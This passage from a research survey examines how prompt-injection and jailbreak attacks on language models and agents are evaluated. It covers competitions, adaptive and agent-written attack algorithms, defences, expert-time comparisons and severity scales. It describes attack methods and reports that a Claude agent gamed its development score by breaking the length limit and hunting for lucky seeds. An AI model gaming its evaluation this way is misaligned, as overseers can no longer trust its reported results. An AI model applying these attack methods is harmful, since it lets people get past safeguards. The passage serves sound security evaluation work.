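### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked AgentDojo agents through a web page that showed the agents' reasoning and tool calls. The participants were not told which defences were active, but they beat every challenge.

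At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while search succeeded in 69% of them. Much of this gap comes from counting the participants as a single attacker, since many people worked on each scenario but search ran only once. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than search, and the other two did worse than search.

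The success rates per submission are harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, 24% of submissions succeeded when PromptGuard was active and 9% when it wasn't, although a filter is unlikely to make attacks easier. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, so someone who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting versions of it. Each counted as another success, so the rate depends partly on how people played the game.

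### Objective, feedback and search

A framework that can only replay its built-in attacks can't run tests like these. A framework's usefulness therefore depends partly on how easily a tester can change an attack's objective, the feedback it uses from each attempt and its search method.

An attack's objective has to fit the defence. An attack on Data Sentinel, for example, must both pass a hidden check and redirect the model, and an objective that covers only one of these will reward attacks that fail. The attack also has to suit the kind of target. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) had to adapt GCG and TAP, both designed for jailbreaks, before using them on agents with tools.

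If an attack's only feedback is success or failure, and every attempt fails, its search is no better than guessing because nothing shows which attempts came closer. *RAISED* (2026) reports this problem in a test of its own defence against a published adaptive attack. The reward stayed at exactly zero for most combinations of model and defence, and the paper does not count this as robustness because the attack had nothing to learn from. To avoid this problem, Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker the target's output and had another LLM rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Running the adapted attack with the defence switched off is a useful check. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defence is not evidence of robustness.

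The search method also affects how often an attack succeeds. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared an attacker that makes independent attempts with one that sees the results of its earlier attempts. For the same number of queries, the attacker that saw its earlier results succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the query budget.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker from Google DeepMind made up of 16 agents in eight teams, which share notes and a list of the best attempts. The attack goals in its 100 scenarios are harmless, such as logging a health reading while the user is booking a tutor. This tests whether the model follows injected instructions when it can't reject them as dangerous.

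Three Gemini Flash models each ran this attack against Gemini 4 Argon with 150 queries per scenario, and each failed in all 100 scenarios. Argon, used as the attacker against itself, succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full budget of 320. A tester with a Flash model could have used the rule of three to estimate a success rate below about 3%, and would have had no sign that a stronger attacker could break a third of the scenarios.

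Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker kept a memory between scenarios. With Argon attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash, the success rate within 150 queries was 65% when the attacker started each scenario from scratch and 95% when it could save and reuse strategies that had worked. However, scenarios that share a memory are not independent trials.

Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce only one open-source adaptive attacker, the one in the framework Prompt Siren. It broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with all the model's defences active, and a version of their own attacker broke 6. They take this as evidence that their attacker is stronger, but a gap of four scenarios could easily be due to chance.

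### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

Adapting an attack takes expert work, which is why Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could automate it. *Claudini* (2026) reports an attempt to automate it with AI agents. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of 33 existing white-box attacks, with their results, and asked it to write a better algorithm. The agent wrote a new version, tested it within a fixed compute budget, read the score and tried again, about 100 times per run. The researchers then scored the algorithms on targets the agent had not seen.

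In one experiment, the agent targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that checks messages for policy violations. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the final test used 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The loss in the table measures how far the model is from giving the output the attacker wants, so a lower loss is better for the attacker.

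| Algorithm | Loss in development | Loss on new requests | Success on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing attack | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent's best, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent's best, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The existing attack did far better than the agent's on the request used for development but far worse on the 40 held-out requests, so testing on the development request alone would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order. However, the researchers picked the best algorithm from each run by its success on the same 40 requests, so the 80% success rate is probably somewhat too high.

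The other experiment avoids this problem. The agent developed its algorithms on three small models, where the task was to make the model output random strings of tokens. The researchers then used the best algorithm for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, which the agent had never worked on. This algorithm made the model output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, while the best existing attack succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning.

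*Claudini* presents this approach as an automated form of adaptive attack and argues that surviving it should be the minimum for any claim of robustness. The first experiment was adaptive, but in the second the agent never saw the defence that its algorithm broke. It therefore produced a stronger general attack, more like an improved AutoAttack. The method also needs the target's weights, so testers can't apply it directly to most commercial models.

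The agents mostly recombined ideas from existing attacks and tuned their settings, and the library they started with mattered a great deal. Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 in development with all 33 attacks to build on, compared with 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. A framework whose attacks are easy to read, change and rescore may therefore be more useful to such an agent than its success rates suggest. Tuning cut the loss of one existing attack from 3.78 to 1.70, so when a new method beats an old one at its default settings, its lead may come from tuning.

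The agents also tried to game the score. After one run had stopped producing real improvements, Claude exceeded the limit on the attack's length and searched for lucky random seeds. This improved the development score but not the results on new requests. Anyone who uses agents to improve a framework's attacks therefore needs hidden test cases and enforced limits.

### Are such attackers realistic?

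Some researchers object that real attackers don't work like this. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who looked for a real attacker who had used gradients and found none. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers that an attacker could run much the same search without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best.

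Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, rather than how hard it is to break. They accept a defence if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with a good cipher, but not if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

A better reply, based on their own data, is that successful searches typically needed only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The objection is stronger when it concerns access. Against the filters, the attacker saw the filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally wouldn't. Wallace and colleagues' attacker also often sees the probability the target model assigned to each token, although they call their threat model realistic because the attacker can change only one tool response or a few unimportant files.

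Both sides can use a result that gives the success rate at several budgets, as the cost curves discussed earlier do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes such figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Adaptive injections into coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

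### Defences that held

Some later defences have done much better than those in the 12-defence study. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that reads the model's internal activity during each conversation and sends suspicious conversations to a separate classifier. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it. They found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

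The comparison with Anthropic's older system is less certain. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in that system in 695,000 attempts. At the same rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four, with about a one-in-eight chance of producing one or none. The results for an intermediate version are another reason for caution. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

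OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against the attacker model GPT-Red, which kept improving as its opponents did. This is closer to the one kind of training that Nasr and colleagues say has worked for images, in which the attacks adapt throughout. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model so far against prompt injection, but add that robustness is far from solved. A test with GPT-Red alone would be weak evidence of GPT-5.6's robustness, because OpenAI trained the model against that attacker.

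Other defences restrict what the system can do, whatever the model decides. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that evolved its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. The only one that did not, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it. Such a check probably works best when the forbidden output is easy to specify, as a password is, and less well for harmful explanations, which can take too many forms.

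Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against rules written by an LLM. In the adaptive attack, they tried to trick this LLM into allowing the malicious action. The average attack success rate over three applications was 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% under the adaptive attack.

An attacker who knows the defence can always use the standard attack instead, so a lower success rate for the adaptive attack means that the adaptive attack was weak. Choosing the better attack for each application gives a success rate of 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the disguise meant to fool the rule-writing LLM also made the instructions less persuasive to the agent. They used a single attack template and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and present the result as preliminary. Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed under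 attack from 45% to 27%.

A stricter design, CaMeL, limits how untrusted data can influence an agent's actions. Nasr and colleagues left out defences of this type because the agent plans before reading any untrusted text, so most of their attacks would have been certain to fail. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves mathematically that injected text can't authorise an action, and none of 12 adaptive attempts got past this restriction. These attempts only check that the software behaves as the proof assumes, and would be little evidence by themselves.

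These designs do not prevent some harms. A poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary, since no tool call is involved. An attacker may also reach a harmful goal using only actions that the rules allow. Testing for that requires a framework that can build attack goals out of permitted actions, and Narisetty and colleagues name this test as their next experiment.

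## Checking automated results against skilled human attackers

Developers who test a model with an attack framework usually want to know how well the model would withstand a skilled human attacker. They can learn this from the framework only if the targets that are hard for it to break are also hard for experts to break. Psychologists check hiring tests similarly, by comparing applicants' scores with how well they later do the job. They call the agreement between the two criterion validity.

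### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Experts at the institute, a government body, looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each model, meaning an attack that works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. They took 10 minutes to find one in the first model and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

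Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, gives two more comparisons.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harms and biological misuse | 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

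The institute gives a single time for each model, and such times depend heavily on luck. If an expert had the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work, and two models were equally hard to break, one would still take at least 42 times as long as the other in about 5% of cases, since $2/(1+42)\approx 0.05$. The institute also picked this pair to illustrate progress, which makes an extreme gap more likely. The experts' methods are better evidence that the second model was harder to break, because they used a publicly known vulnerability on the first but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second.

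The time experts need therefore depends on what they already know. Someone who already had the second jailbreak could presumably have applied it in minutes. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and adds that his team's attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. Seven hours of work by a better-equipped team would indicate a stronger defence than seven hours did in 2025.

A framework's score can be compared with the time experts need to break a model only within one domain of harm, which matters to anyone using the score as a forecast. For example, a framework that sends general harmful requests could rate a model as weak even though experts need hours to break its biological safeguards.

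The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025. Some defences have since resisted attacks for much longer. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on Constitutional Classifiers++, but this figure isn't comparable with the 10 minutes or the seven hours because it combines many people's work and none of them achieved a full success.

### Capability as a predictor of resistance

The institute also compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, so GPQA scores account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The robustness figures come from replaying attacks that people had written in a public competition and don't involve expert hours.

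A later competition gave almost the same figure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success (R² = 0.096). With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. The best estimate is a weak link, but the data don't rule out a strong one or none.

The LLM attackers that Panfilov and colleagues tested, by contrast, clearly struggled against more capable targets. If human attackers really don't, a framework's scores will poorly predict expert results on the most capable models. The studies used different models and attack goals, so this is still a hypothesis to test.

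### How Gray Swan reuses competition attacks

Gray Swan pays members of the public to attack anonymous models, then uses successful attacks to test other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the first large test of this kind for agents. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. More than 60,000 succeeded.

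*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark by filtering the successful attacks with a stricter LLM judge and sampling up to five for each combination of model and scenario. It then tested these 4,700 attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks per scenario broke nearly all of them on most models.

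Dziemian and colleagues did the same with a competition on indirect prompt injection, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The researchers sampled 2,679 of the 8,648 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each model and scenario, and ran them on all 13 models and two others.

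Gray Swan repeats these competitions so that the attacks don't go out of date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the competition to test a new model, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, October 2026) reports a new version for AI agents with $300,000 in prizes.

In the company's latest general competition, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages led to a break. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke anything. Nasr and colleagues warn that such averages mix experts with beginners and with people who submit the same thing repeatedly. A framework that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has a higher success rate than the competition average,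 but that is little evidence of how it compares with a skilled attacker.

Gray Swan's standing benchmarks measure the chance of breaking a model's safeguards in one attempt. For biological misuse, the November figures are 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All three have lower rates for chemical misuse, whereas FAR.AI's search found biology to be the best-defended domain. The two organisations tested different models with different requests, so both results may be right, but testers can't assume that one organisation's ranking of domains will match another's.

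### What a replay loses

A replayed attack is static, even if a person carefully adapted it to its original target, and it often fails on a different one. Zou (2025), a Gray Swan researcher, reports in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of the attacks from the company's competition also worked on other models.

Replays don't even reproduce the original results reliably. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, among others, at least half worked again. Such a drop is expected because the researchers picked attacks that had succeeded once, and some had succeeded by luck.

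The ranking of models can change too. In the live competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to break by a wide margin, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding. In the replay, attacks on it succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. Replay rates are higher overall because the set contains only attacks that had worked on at least one model. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust in both, at 0.5% live and 2.5% in the replay.

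A replay score depends largely on which models the attacks were developed against. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had been found on Opus, so a strong model's replay score mostly reflects its resistance to attacks that people developed against weaker models.

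This gives new models an advantage. About 67 of the attacks worked on Opus in the replay, and at least 22 of those were among the 44 that people had developed against it. So roughly a third or more of the successful attacks on Opus came from less than 2% of the set. A model that nobody attacked in the competition has no such attacks in the set, which by itself improves its score.

The size of this advantage varies. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, had a replay rate of 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At most 369 of the attacks (nine in each of 41 scenarios) had been found on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of them had worked again, that model's rate on the remaining attacks would be 36%. Most of the improvement therefore isn't due to the choice of attacks, but the replay doesn't measure how Gemini 3 Pro would do against people attacking it directly.

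*CounterSteer* (2026) replayed human attacks from another challenge, LLMail-Inject, on an open OpenAI model. The attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time with the scenario's own prompt defences and 25.4% without them. At least 90% of the successes without defences came from attacks that imitate the format of conversation turns or tool calls. Attacks built to evade a detector, for example with encodings, almost never worked. The paper points out that it tested replayed attacks, not attackers adapting live to its defence. An attacker who had tailored an encoding to one detector would need to adapt it for another.

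A few people can also have a large effect on such a test. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Finally, the live and replayed rates both describe models without their usual protection, because Gray Swan asked providers to switch off any separate filters. Participants could also see the whole conversation before writing an attack. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models and on open-weight models. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but if they train on these attacks, a later model may resist a replay without being any harder for a person to break.

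### Automated and manual attacks on Crucible

People did better than an automated search in Nasr and colleagues' competition, but Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a practice site run by their employer, Dreadnode. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

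Crucible's 30 challenges work like a capture-the-flag contest in computer security. The user tries to get a hidden string, the flag, out of an application built on an LLM. In one challenge, the flag is in a database table that the chatbot is instructed not to reveal. Users can type into a chat window or send messages with a program.

The two percentages are solve rates, which count each combination of a user and a challenge once, as solved or unsolved, however many attempts the user made. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the comparison has the any-of-K problem from the section on counting attempts. If every attempt had an independent 1.97% chance of success, a session of eight attempts would solve the challenge 15% of the time, and a session of 472 almost always would. The challenges varied far too much in difficulty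 for this calculation to be accurate, but extra attempts alone could easily produce a 22-point gap.

Users also chose whether to automate. Those who wrote a program were probably more skilled, and certainly more persistent, than those who typed a few messages and left. Mulla and colleagues added to this difference by inferring automation from behaviour. Their starting rules labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who gave up after five messages counted as a manual failure.

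Choosing easier challenges doesn't explain the gap. If each challenge's manual solve rate is weighted by how many users automated it, the manual average is about 48%, almost the same as before.

In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user also had manual sessions on the same challenge. The solve rate was 63.1% for these hybrid cases and 76.9% for the 160 purely automated ones. Users may well have tried both methods because the first one had failed, so the gap doesn't show that human involvement hurts.

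Successful manual attackers took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for successful automated ones. Mulla and colleagues warn that this difference also reflects selection, because people tend not to write programs for challenges they can quickly solve by hand.

The 22-point gap may not carry over to the safeguards of frontier models, for several reasons. A flag is either right or wrong, so a program can check thousands of replies without misjudging any. Checking automatically whether an answer about weapons is accurate and complete is much harder. Crucible also let one user make 37,698 attempts, while a commercial provider might ban an account long before that. Finally, a single lucky reply solves a challenge, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in a domain.

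There is little evidence from brig1, the hardest Crucible challenge, that automation helps against a strong defence. About 6% of users who automated their attacks succeeded (one of roughly 16), compared with 4% of those who attacked manually. Automation did better on some other hard challenges, but the numbers were similarly small. Most people in the study were ordinary users, and 41% never solved a challenge, so the manual success rate doesn't measure expert skill.

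### A study of whether scores predict expert results

To test whether a framework's scores predict expert success, researchers would run the framework on a set of targets and deposit the scores, along with the software version, settings and judge, before any expert starts. They would then recruit experts who had neither worked on these targets nor seen the scores, and give them a fixed number of hours on each target. Hours are a fairer limit than attempts because, as Nasr and colleagues note, each attempt takes far more effort for a person than for a program.

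The targets' model versions and filters have to stay the same, so both tests should take place within a short period. The experts should see the targets under false names. They should also see them in different orders, because a jailbreak found on one model may work on the next within minutes. People should judge the experts' results, because if one LLM judge scored both tests, its mistakes about a particular target would affect both rankings and make them agree more than they should.

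The researchers would rank the targets from easiest to hardest by framework score and again by expert time. Targets that survive the full time would come last, ordered by the share of attack goals the experts reached. The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of targets and $d_i$ is the difference between target $i$'s two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For eight targets without ties, the formula becomes $1-\sum d_i^2/84$. The correlation must then reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so the squared differences can add up to at most 22.

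The table gives this threshold for other numbers of targets, with the approximate chance of reaching it if the true correlation is 0.7.

| Targets | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.89 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.74 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 15 | 0.52 | 85% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 95% |

A study with eight targets would therefore miss a fairly strong correlation more than half the time. Even an observed correlation of 0.74 would have a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.95. Fifteen targets would be a more sensible minimum, and they should come from many developers, since models from the same family tend to share weaknesses.

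Luck in the experts' results lowers the correlation further. If $R_f$ is the correlation between two runs of the framework and $R_e$ the correlation between two independent groups of experts, then approximately

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_f R_e}$$

With $R_f = 0.9$ and $R_e = 0.6$, a framework that tracked the targets' real difficulty perfectly would show a correlation of only about 0.73. At least two experts should therefore work on each target separately, so that the researchers can estimate $R_e$ and tell whether a low correlation comes from a poor framework or from unreliable expert results.

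A significant correlation can still hide the error that matters most. Suppose two rankings of eight targets put seven of them in the same order, but the target that the framework rates as most robust is the fourth easiest for experts to break. The squared rank differences add up to 20 and the correlation is 0.76, which is significant. Yet a company that used the framework to pick the safest model would get one that experts break sooner than four of the other seven. The study should therefore publish both rankings in full.

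The choice of targets can also make prediction look easier than it is. Almost any framework can tell an undefended model from a heavily defended one, and a few such pairs will raise the correlation. The framework should predict better than simpler predictors do. Capability seems to be a weak predictor, but Dziemian and colleagues found that robustness depends strongly on the model family. If knowing who made a model predicts expert time as well as the framework does, the framework adds nothing to the forecast.

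The best-known comparisons each lack part of this design, though a less prominent study may include all of it. Timm and colleagues found a correlation between random and expert-guided attacks, but it covers only two models. Nasr and colleagues had people and an automated search attack the same scenarios, but compared their success rates without testing whether one predicted the other. Dziemian and colleagues have live and replayed results for 13 models, but the replayed attacks came from the live competition, so the two sets of results are not independent.

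The expert time needed is modest by the field's standards. Two experts each spending ten hours on each of 15 targets would take 300 hours in total, less than a fifth of the time red-teamers spent on Constitutional Classifiers++ alone. Ten hours would have been enough for every jailbreak in the institute's published comparisons. On the strongest current models, however, many attempts might fail within that time, and their ranking would then be based on partial results.

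## From test success to harm in deployed systems

A jailbreak can pass every expert check and still cause no harm. To cause harm, the model's answer has to be correct and give the attacker something they couldn't easily find elsewhere. The attack also has to work on the product people use, before the provider notices and stops it. If the target is an agent, it has to carry out the requested action. Most attack success rates (ASRs) measure only whether the model complied, so they can greatly overstate or understate how dangerous a technique is.

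### Correct and useful answers

HarmBench's rule of counting faulty attempts as successes suits a test of whether a model refuses, but a faulty answer is of little use to an attacker. The jailbreak itself can cause the faults, because a model that has to decode a cipher or stay in character may solve a problem less well than it would if someone asked directly. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax:

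$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0}$$

Here $A_0$ is the model's accuracy when it answers freely and $A_J$ is the accuracy of the answers it gives under the jailbreak. Measuring these accuracies on weapons questions is difficult because only specialists can check the answers. A tester can instead instruct a model to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then use the jailbreak to get past that instruction. If the model normally solves 80% of the problems but only 50% under the jailbreak, the tax is 37.5%. The tax on maths may differ from the tax on chemistry, where an answer can depend more on remembered facts than on reasoning.

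The tax can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows.

| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that comply | 80% | 40% |
| Correct answers among those replies | 25% | 75% |
| Correct harmful answers overall | 20% | 30% |

A judge that only checks for compliance would rate A twice as effective as B, although B produces more usable answers.

More detailed scoring helps. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety, each with its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. A reply that sounds dangerous but lacks the specific content should score low. However, the quality of each list depends on the knowledge of the experts who write it, and a reply can satisfy every question and still be useless because of an error elsewhere.

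Many serious harms also require more than one answer from the model, which is why Davies contrasts universal jailbreaks with getting a single toxic reply. If a process has 20 steps and each answer is correct 90% of the time, all 20 are correct only about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$). At 99% per step, all 20 are correct about 82% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and the attacker can't spot them. Someone writing malicious code can run it, see that it fails and ask again. A mistake in a chemical procedure may be much harder to notice, so the same jailbreak tax probably gives more protection in chemistry than in cyber.

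### The product around the model

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards at two levels, the model and the system around it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls, and offline monitoring, which examines conversations afterwards. A test of the model alone includes only the safety training. The difference can be large. In FAR.AI's test, Google's interface, not Gemini itself, stopped almost all the plain biology requests. Artificial Analysis therefore looks separately at refusals by the provider's interface and by the model.

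The bare model is still the right target if attackers can download the weights. For a hosted model, testing the bare model shows what would happen if the outer safeguards failed.

Products also differ in what they're meant to block. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 divide cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended handling |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block |
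| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws in code | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

A framework with goals from the third category would count successes that Anthropic does not consider highly concerning. System prompt leaks, one of the five categories of attack goal in Orq's comparison, are a clearer example, because Anthropic does not try to prevent them and publishes its own system prompts. A leak could still be serious for a company that had put a password in its chatbot's prompt.

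High-risk requests cause a different problem for judges. A criminal and a security consultant hired to test a network may send the same message. The harm depends on who is asking and whether the network's owner agreed, which a judge can't determine from the transcript alone.

### Monitoring and account bans

Frameworks usually make as many attempts as the budget allows, but a real attacker may lose the account first. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $d$. The chance of succeeding before a ban is then

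$$S=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

| Success probability per attempt | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |

An attack that works once in a hundred tries will almost certainly succeed eventually if the attacker can keep trying without being banned. If each failure carries a 5% chance of a ban, the attack succeeds on 17% of accounts. Bans lower the success rate of attacks that rely on repetition far more than that of attacks that usually work the first time, so a ranking of attacks by whether any of K tries succeeds may not hold on a monitored service.

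Replacement accounts weaken this protection. An attacker with ten accounts and a 17% chance of success on each would succeed with at least one about 84% of the time. This is why Gleave's point about resellers matters, and why his proposed deposit would help.

Monitoring can also limit harm after an attack succeeds. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes three possible responses to a cyber request: allow it, monitor it or block it. A request that gets through may therefore still alert the provider. The alert comes too late to prevent a single harmful answer, but the provider could still interrupt a 20-step process.

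A framework can't measure $d$ if the provider has given the tester permission to attack, because the provider then leaves the account open. The provider could record when its monitoring would have banned each test account, and the tester could count only the successes before that point. Even a perfect ban protects only one provider's models, because the attacker can move to another provider. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes a similar point in its subtitle, which describes frontier AI as "only as safe as its weakest model".

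### Actions by agents

An agent's reply is a poor guide to harm. The agent may say it has sent money when it never called the payment tool, or it may send the money without mentioning it. A judge that reads only the reply gets both cases wrong.

Agent tests differ in how close they come to a real action. In Orq's test, a successful attack produced only text, while Zhou and colleagues checked what the application had done. Dziemian and colleagues usually also required the agent to hide the action from the user. This is stricter because a user who sees the action may be able to reverse it.

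These criteria can give very different rates for the same attack. Suppose 100 injected emails lead an assistant to agree to a transfer 40 times. It calls the payment tool in 25 of those cases, the bank's rules allow 10 of the payments, and the user fails to notice 4. The ASR could be 40%, 25%, 10% or 4%, and only the last two depend on the product's permissions and its users. Testers should also look at failed attacks, because an agent that deletes half of a folder before an error stops it has still done damage.

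### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government shut down access to the model over an alleged jailbreak that worked only for a narrow range of cyber tasks, according to AI Frontiers. No agreed scale existed for rating how serious the jailbreak was. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also saw the need for a shared scale and began developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

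The Frontier Model Forum's proposal of November 2026 grades a jailbreak by three criteria, which Ferreira lists as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble three of the four axes in Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale that Anthropic, a Forum member, had published that summer. The two proposals are separate, and the Forum may score its criteria differently. CJS covers only cybersecurity but explains each axis in detail.

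Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if many outputs are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated "informational", or CJS-0.

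The scope criterion corresponds to what Anthropic calls breadth, which is the number of distinct targets, tasks or attack types for which the technique provides that gain. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of deployment corresponds to ease of weaponization. It measures the effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack, and the score is higher if the user needs little skill with language models.

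Anthropic's fourth axis, discoverability, has no counterpart among the Forum's three criteria. A technique gets the full score if it is public, and 0 if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential.

The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak combines with another open one, but they can't lower it.

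Suppose a framework reports that one technique succeeded on 70 of 100 cyber goals. A security expert reads the 70 replies and finds that 45 repeat what free tools already provide, 15 contain code that doesn't work, and 10 contain working exploits that would save a professional several days. All 10 exploits target the same type of web application flaw.

| Criterion | Finding | Effect on the score |
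|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Ten useful replies, but the user must tell them from 15 broken ones | Above zero, below the top |
| Scope (breadth) | Many targets, one type of flaw | Low to middling |
| Ease of deployment (weaponization) | The user pastes in a fixed text and the model does the rest | High |
| Discoverability (Anthropic only) | The technique combines published tricks | At or near the full score |

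The 70% success rate doesn't appear in any row. If other widely available models could write the same ten exploits, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even though its success rate would be the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been severe when nobody else could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output scores zero. A severity rating therefore needs a date, and testers have to repeat the rating as other tools improve.

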